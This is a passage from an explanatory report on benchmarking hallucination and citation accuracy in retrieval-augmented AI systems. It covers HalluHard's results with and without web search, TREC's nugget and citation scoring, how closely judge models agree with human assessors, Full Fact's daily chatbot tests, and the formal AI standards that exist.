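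Legal AI companies also run their own tests. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes problems that the legal AI company Harvey and its partner chose because leading models couldn't solve them even with web search. The set is therefore useful for tracking progress, but a failure rate on it would be far higher than in ordinary work. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters had attorneys review CoCounsel Legal on 50 tasks from the company's own benchmark. None of these tests repeats the 202 questions on the newer Lexis and Westlaw products, which would be the most direct way to update the 2024 rates. A repeat would still need some new questions, because the old ones are public and the vendors saw them when the researchers typed them in.

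### HalluHard and the effect of web search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reuses some of those legal questions and tests general-purpose models with and without live web search. It has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the model answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation has three answers. The model has to cite sources for its factual claims.

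For everything except coding, the scoring works like this:

1. A language model extracts claims and their citations from each answer, and the researchers sample up to five.
2. The judge searches the web for the cited source, with up to five rounds of searching.
3. It opens the full text, including PDFs, and picks out the most relevant parts.
4. It decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim is a hallucination.

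A search result's short preview may not contain the relevant sentence, so opening the full text matters. One model claimed that the SimpleQA benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited a real paper on the benchmark, but according to that paper, the answers must not change over time. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with people 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

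For coding, the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist and fails the whole answer if it finds one. To save money, the researchers used 100 starting questions from each of the other subjects and all 200 on coding. These are the hallucination rates for the two models they tested both ways, which date from late 2025:

| | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
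|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the average rate for both models, but GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 without search and worse with it. The effect also varied by subject. Search cut Opus 4.5's rate by about two-thirds on medical guidelines but didn't lower it on coding, where GPT-5.2's rate halved. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on coding, but those increases could be chance. Even so, a company choosing a model for medical questions would pick a different one from a company choosing a model for code.

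Search was much better at preventing invented sources than invented details. On research papers, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share whose content the source didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and because Claude cited encyclopedias more often while GPT cited more papers. If so, the gap between the models partly reflects their search tools and choice of sources. The researchers left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links Gemini returned.

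### When the agent keeps searching and the web keeps changing

When an agent searches repeatedly, the tester has no fixed context to score against. The agent may open 30 pages, quote four and cite two. A claim might be supported by a page the agent opened but didn't cite, or by one it never opened but the judge found later. The benchmark has to specify which of these count. HalluHard checks citations by fetching the pages itself, but a page may have changed since the model read it. Suppose an agent reads on Monday that the Bob Marley museum opened in 1987, and an editor corrects the page to 1986 on Tuesday. A judge that opens the page on Wednesday will mark the claim as unsupported, although the agent accurately reported what it read.

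Saving the text of every page the agent opens, with the time, would solve this problem, but the test still wouldn't be repeatable, because the agent may choose other search terms on a second run and find other pages. A frozen copy of part of the web gives every agent the same material, but it may lack the page that a clever search would have found. A test on a frozen copy also can't measure how well an agent finds recent news.

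Products also change. Magesh and colleagues noticed that the tools' answers, especially those from Lexis+ AI, changed even during their study, and they couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed the model or something else. Scores also vary by chance. If an agent has an 80% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, its scores on two runs will differ by about 3 points on average, even if nothing has changed. Vals AI submitted each question at least three times for this reason.

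Errors can also build up. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and later steps never repair a mistake, the chain is right only 60% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, but they can also build on them. An agent that wrongly reads 1987 as the museum's opening year may next search for ministers who attended events in Kingston in 1987. It could then name a minister from a genuine news report and give a wrong answer in which every claim has a source.

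HalluHard similarly found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later ones, and that hallucination rates generally rose as the conversation went on. In coding, however, rates fell in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. A test of an agent should therefore score the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. To compare two agents on the live web, a tester would also need to run both several times over the same few days, so that changes to the web affect them about equally.

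## Who could set a shared standard, and how far have they got?

Comparisons are fairer when an outside organiser gives everyone the same questions, documents and deadline. The US standards institute NIST has done this for search systems for over 30 years through the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). In 2024, TREC added a RAG track, a shared task that research groups can enter. It is probably the closest thing the field has to an accepted benchmark.

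### Required facts and checked citations

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round. Sixteen groups entered 51 complete RAG systems or versions of them, which TREC calls runs. Nine groups entered another 25 runs that used passages the organisers had chosen, so that differences between retrievers couldn't affect the results. Every run used the same public collection of web pages and answered 105 requests in up to 400 words each, with citations for individual sentences.

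TREC scores answers by "nuggets", small facts that a good answer should contain, because some requests have no single correct answer. One request, for example, asked how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business. *NuggetIndex* (2026) traces the idea of nuggets to TREC's earlier question-answering tracks. Language models now draft the nuggets from relevant documents and mark the essential ones as vital. For some requests, NIST's assessors then edit the list. A person or a judge model decides whether the answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

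Here are five nuggets for the sport request, slightly shortened, and the result for one answer:

| Nugget | Vital? | In the answer? | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is very unequal and controversial | Yes | Fully | Pay |
| Events such as the Olympics foster national pride | Yes | Partly | Culture |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Yes | Partly | Business |
| Sport fosters social cohesion and community identity | No | Fully | Society |
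| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | No | No | Business |

TREC's main score counts only the vital nuggets that the answer contains in full. In this example, that is 1 out of 3, or 33%. Half credit for partial matches would raise the score to 67%. TREC also reports how many topics have at least one full match, here 2 out of 4.

Nugget scores show what an answer omits, which faithfulness scores don't. But an answer that contains every nugget loses no points for also naming a minister who doesn't exist. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) states that its scores don't consider hallucinations.

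TREC therefore checks citations separately. An assessor compares each sentence with the first passage it cites and gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose an answer has three sentences, of which one has partial support, one has full support and one has no citation:

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 citations = 75%

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 sentences = 50%

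Half credit avoids ALCE's problem with citations that partly support a statement, but checking only the first citation penalizes statements that need two sources. The sentence "It opened five years after Marley's death" needs both the *Gleaner* report and the biography, so it could get at most half a point.

The 2025 results show why TREC needs both scores. In this table, people made the judgements in the first two columns of figures:

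| Run | Vital nuggets fully covered | Citation recall | Citation recall according to GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 39% | 36% | 50% |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 37% | 37% | 58% |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 19% | 79% | 87% |
| no-llm-refined | 6% | 84% | 95% |

The last run had the best citations of the runs that people checked, but the worst coverage of the 20 runs whose nuggets people matched by hand. Its name suggests that it copied text from the passages instead of having a language model write an answer, and copied text is easy to cite accurately.

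A sister track, RAGTIME, uses news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. It combines the two checks by counting a nugget only if the citations support the sentence that contains it (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026).

### How well judge models match NIST's assessors

Since 2024, TREC has tested whether judge models can replace its assessors. In the initial results, which covered 45 runs on 21 requests, automatic nugget scores for whole runs correlated strongly with mostly manual ones. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) found closer agreement when people had worked on the nuggets and the model only matched them to answers.

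Agreement on individual labels was much weaker. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), GPT-4o and a human assessor chose the same label, out of three, for 56% of citations. The figure rose to 72% when assessors saw GPT-4o's label first and could correct it. Some of that rise may come from assessors accepting labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

The 2025 results follow the same pattern. Upadhyay and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, ranked whole runs by citation support much as people did, but agreed with them less on individual requests. The model was also more lenient than people, as the table shows, and more lenient to some runs than to others. One run ranked 17th on citation recall when people judged it and 6th when the model did.

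Automatic nugget matching also produced higher scores. With the same human-edited nuggets, GPT-4.1 scored all 20 hand-scored runs higher than people did, raising Kun-Third from 39% to 48%. But in 2024, *The Great Nugget Recall* had found that models matched nuggets more strictly than NIST's assessors. A fixed correction for judge bias therefore wouldn't work from one year to the next.

Judging whether a passage is relevant was even harder. The best automatic entry in 2025 gave the same rating as the assessors, on a scale from 0 to 4, only 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21.

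### In 2026, readers preferred the answer with fewer required facts

The 2026 track uses a new collection of about 563 million documents, with 119 requests and a limit of 1,024 words. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the official scores for the team's seven runs. A judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, decided whether each answer contained the required facts. People also chose the better answer in each of a set of pairs.

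These human comparisons included two of the seven runs. One, owa-glm5, used the open model GLM-5 and cost about $0.52 per answer. The other, sol-research-first, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cost about $2.82. The preference ratings below come from a statistical model of wins and losses, fitted separately for each batch of requests.

| | owa-glm5 | sol-research-first |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 (17 requests): vital facts covered | 85% | 89% |
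| Batch 1: human preference rating | 1,213 | 1,063 |
| Batch 2 (25 requests): vital facts covered, nuggets written by people | 55% | 68% |
| Batch 2: vital facts covered, nuggets generated by models | 29% | 65% |
| Batch 2: human preference rating | 1,049 | 1,125 |

On 13 of the 17 requests in the first batch, people preferred the run that covered less. On a request about school safety, owa-glm5 covered a quarter of the vital facts and won 13 of 14 comparisons, while the other run covered three-quarters and won only six. The cheaper run's answers were shorter and easier to read, but Zendel and colleagues found no link between how much easier an answer was to read and how strongly people preferred it.

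The preference reversed in the second batch, although that difference could be due to chance. Both the requests and the procedure had changed. Assessors in the first batch compared the answers as a whole, while those in the second wrote nuggets from the documents before comparing the answers, which probably made them pay more attention to missing facts.

The source of the nuggets also had a large effect on scores. For the second batch, with the same judge, the median run in the track covered 49% of the vital nuggets written by people and 16% of those generated by models. Longer answers tended to score better, especially on the generated nuggets. A developer could therefore raise a system's score by making its answers longer, though readers might like them less.

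TREC's 2025 and 2026 scores leave out uncertainty, because they don't cover how confident a system is. The citation check tests whether the cited sources support an answer, but not whether they led the system to give it, so it measures only part of interpretability. Of the three, TREC measures reliability best, though it checks answers only against its own collection.

### Full Fact asks the same questions every day

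Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, based its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark on what the public needs, and tests chatbots as people use them. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October 2026. The team asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and people scored the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news story that seems to describe the same report, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

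Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out five criteria:

| Criterion | What the scorers look for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that represent the evidence correctly |
| Transparency | Signs of uncertainty, good sources, admitted limitations, and a clear line between fact and opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, and awareness that knowledge may be out of date |
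| Consistency | Materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Balanced answers on democratic questions that don't spread misinformation |

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and several presented a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Chatbots were also inconsistent about naming sources, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

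The benchmark's most useful feature is that it asks its questions every day. Suppose a chatbot gets the museum's opening year right on four days out of five. A test on a single day would probably miss the problem, but ten weeks of daily answers would include about 14 errors.

Repeating the questions doesn't broaden the set, though. If a chatbot handled 80% of 22 questions well, the margin of error for similar questions would be about 17 percentage points either way. Full Fact plans more reports over the next year, which could reduce this problem if they add questions.

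The "transparency" heading combines giving sources with expressing doubt, which a RAG benchmark needs to measure separately. A chatbot that links to good sources but never expresses doubt could get the same mark as one that expresses doubt but gives no sources. Expressing doubt also doesn't show that a chatbot is calibrated, since it could add "I may be wrong" to every answer. Like other tests of finished products, this one can't show what caused an outdated answer.

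In August 2026, Full Fact wrote that there was no independent, public-interest mechanism for systematically evaluating these services. But others had run large one-off tests. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, describes one in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries scored more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing, context, and how well they separated fact from opinion.

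Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but about 36% contained a factual error. The reported failure rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

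These projects all cover accuracy and sourcing, but each uses its own questions and marking scheme, so nobody can combine their results into one ranking.

### Formal standards mostly cover processes

The main formal documents on AI quality give organisations guidance on managing and measuring their systems, but don't prescribe a test for RAG answers.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which contains the definition of reliability used earlier, has been available as voluntary guidance since January 2023. It describes a process for finding, measuring and managing risks, and lets organisations choose their own tests. Its voluntary companion, the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, is more relevant to RAG because it suggests that organisations verify the sources and citations in a model's output before and after release. But it doesn't define citation support or set a minimum score.

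In December 2023, ISO and IEC, which develop international standards, published ISO/IEC 42001, a full standard that sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can certify companies against it, but a certificate is only evidence about a company's procedures and doesn't measure how often its chatbot is right.

Two ISO/IEC technical specifications, which rank below full standards, cover narrower subjects. TS 4213, from 2022, describes how to measure classifier performance. A tester could apply it to a hallucination detector that sorts claims into supported and unsupported, but the specification has no method for scoring a written answer with citations. TS 6254, from 2025, describes aims and approaches for explainability and interpretability, and is more a shared vocabulary than a test.

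The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and to come with instructions that state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the technical detail. Their standards were originally due in 2025 but were still unfinished at the end of that year. Whether a RAG system counts as high-risk depends on its use, so these rules would cover some medical systems but probably not the museum chatbot.

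MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, has gone further and built a test. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, grades chatbots on their responses to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime. The benchmark shows that rival developers can support a common test. But it measures harmful responses, so an answer that dates the museum to 1987 would not lower a chatbot's grade.

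### Why nobody has filled the gap

Researchers can publish a new benchmark as a paper, while correcting an old one gets less attention. That may explain why RAGTruth's two corrections, RAGTruth++ and RAGTruth-Enhance, came out separately under new names. Both were useful, but a developer who wants to report a score must now choose among three versions.

TREC has institutional backing, which helps with upkeep. NIST's *2025 RAG Search Track* (2025) makes the requests, relevance judgements and nuggets available for reuse, and outside researchers reuse TREC's methods. For example, *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (2026) adopts the 2024 nugget scoring to compare ways of wording a search. But the track changes every year. Between 2025 and 2026, it replaced the document collection and more than doubled the word limit, so a higher score in 2026 wouldn't show that systems had improved.

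TREC Auto-Judge, a newer project, tries to preserve the judges as well. Entrants build software that scores all the runs in a track, and the organisers study where these judges succeed and fail. The proposal includes keeping the submitted software working after the event so others can run it on new or altered data. Entries for the 2026 test closed on October 14.

Human labelling is the largest practical obstacle. NIST's assessors scored nuggets for only 22 of the 105 requests in 2025, and citations for 17. If each answer had 15 sentences, checking one citation per sentence for all 76 runs and 105 requests would take about 120,000 judgements. At one minute each, that is 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. For RAGTIME, assessors checked 24,399 sentences against the nuggets, and judge models still had to fill gaps in the citation labels.

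Cost pushes organisers towards judge models, which brings back the circularity problem. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) accepts judge models as standard practice because "human annotation at scale is infeasible", and notes that human-written nuggets reduce the risk. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) warns more strongly that if a language model writes the nuggets, a RAG system built on a similar model can predict them and write its answer to match. The paper found only one public RAG benchmark whose nuggets people had written without a model's help, a 2024 TREC pilot on report writing.

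Companies can afford to run benchmarks, but many of them sell what they test. Vectara and Google, for example, have leaderboards in markets where they sell products. This gives rivals a reason to prefer another test, even if the scores are right. Access can also be a problem. Readers have to fill in a form with their contact details to get the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), an audit of 11 chatbots by the company NewsGuard.

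Shared evaluations are also hard to apply to private documents. TREC requires every citation to point to its public collection, because assessors have to open the cited passage. A hospital therefore can't enter a system that answers from patient records, or publish those records so that others can check its score. It could still download a tested judge and run it on its own files. Auto-Judge's reusable software would make this easier, but the hospital would still need to label some of its system's answers to measure how often the judge was wrong.

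### The case for many tests

A single standard may also be the wrong goal. Zendel and colleagues conclude from their TREC results that developers should choose evaluation methods to suit a system's purpose and combine several. A researcher who wants a thorough report may value coverage most, while someone who wants a quick briefing may prefer the answer people chose in the first batch, even though it left more out.

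Specialised tests can also find faults that a general one would miss. An American test would be unlikely to include Full Fact's questions about rules that differ between England and Scotland. The Open Data Institute (ODI) built CitizenQuery-UK for questions about British government services, where a wrong answer could lead someone to miss out on a benefit or make a tax mistake. The ODI found that the quality of every model's answers varied widely, with a long tail of poor ones, and that giving models examples to follow, a common way to improve answers, made their answers to these questions less accurate. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes a call for more independent benchmarks rather than a single shared one.

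The main objection to having many tests is that a vendor with 20 to choose from can advertise the three it wins. Buyers also can't compare a legal product's "hallucination rate" with a medical product's if one test counts unsupported claims and the other counts wrong answers. To solve this, a legal benchmark and a medical one could use the same definition of citation support, report calibration the same way and publish the same details about their judges, while each kept its own questions, documents and minimum scores.
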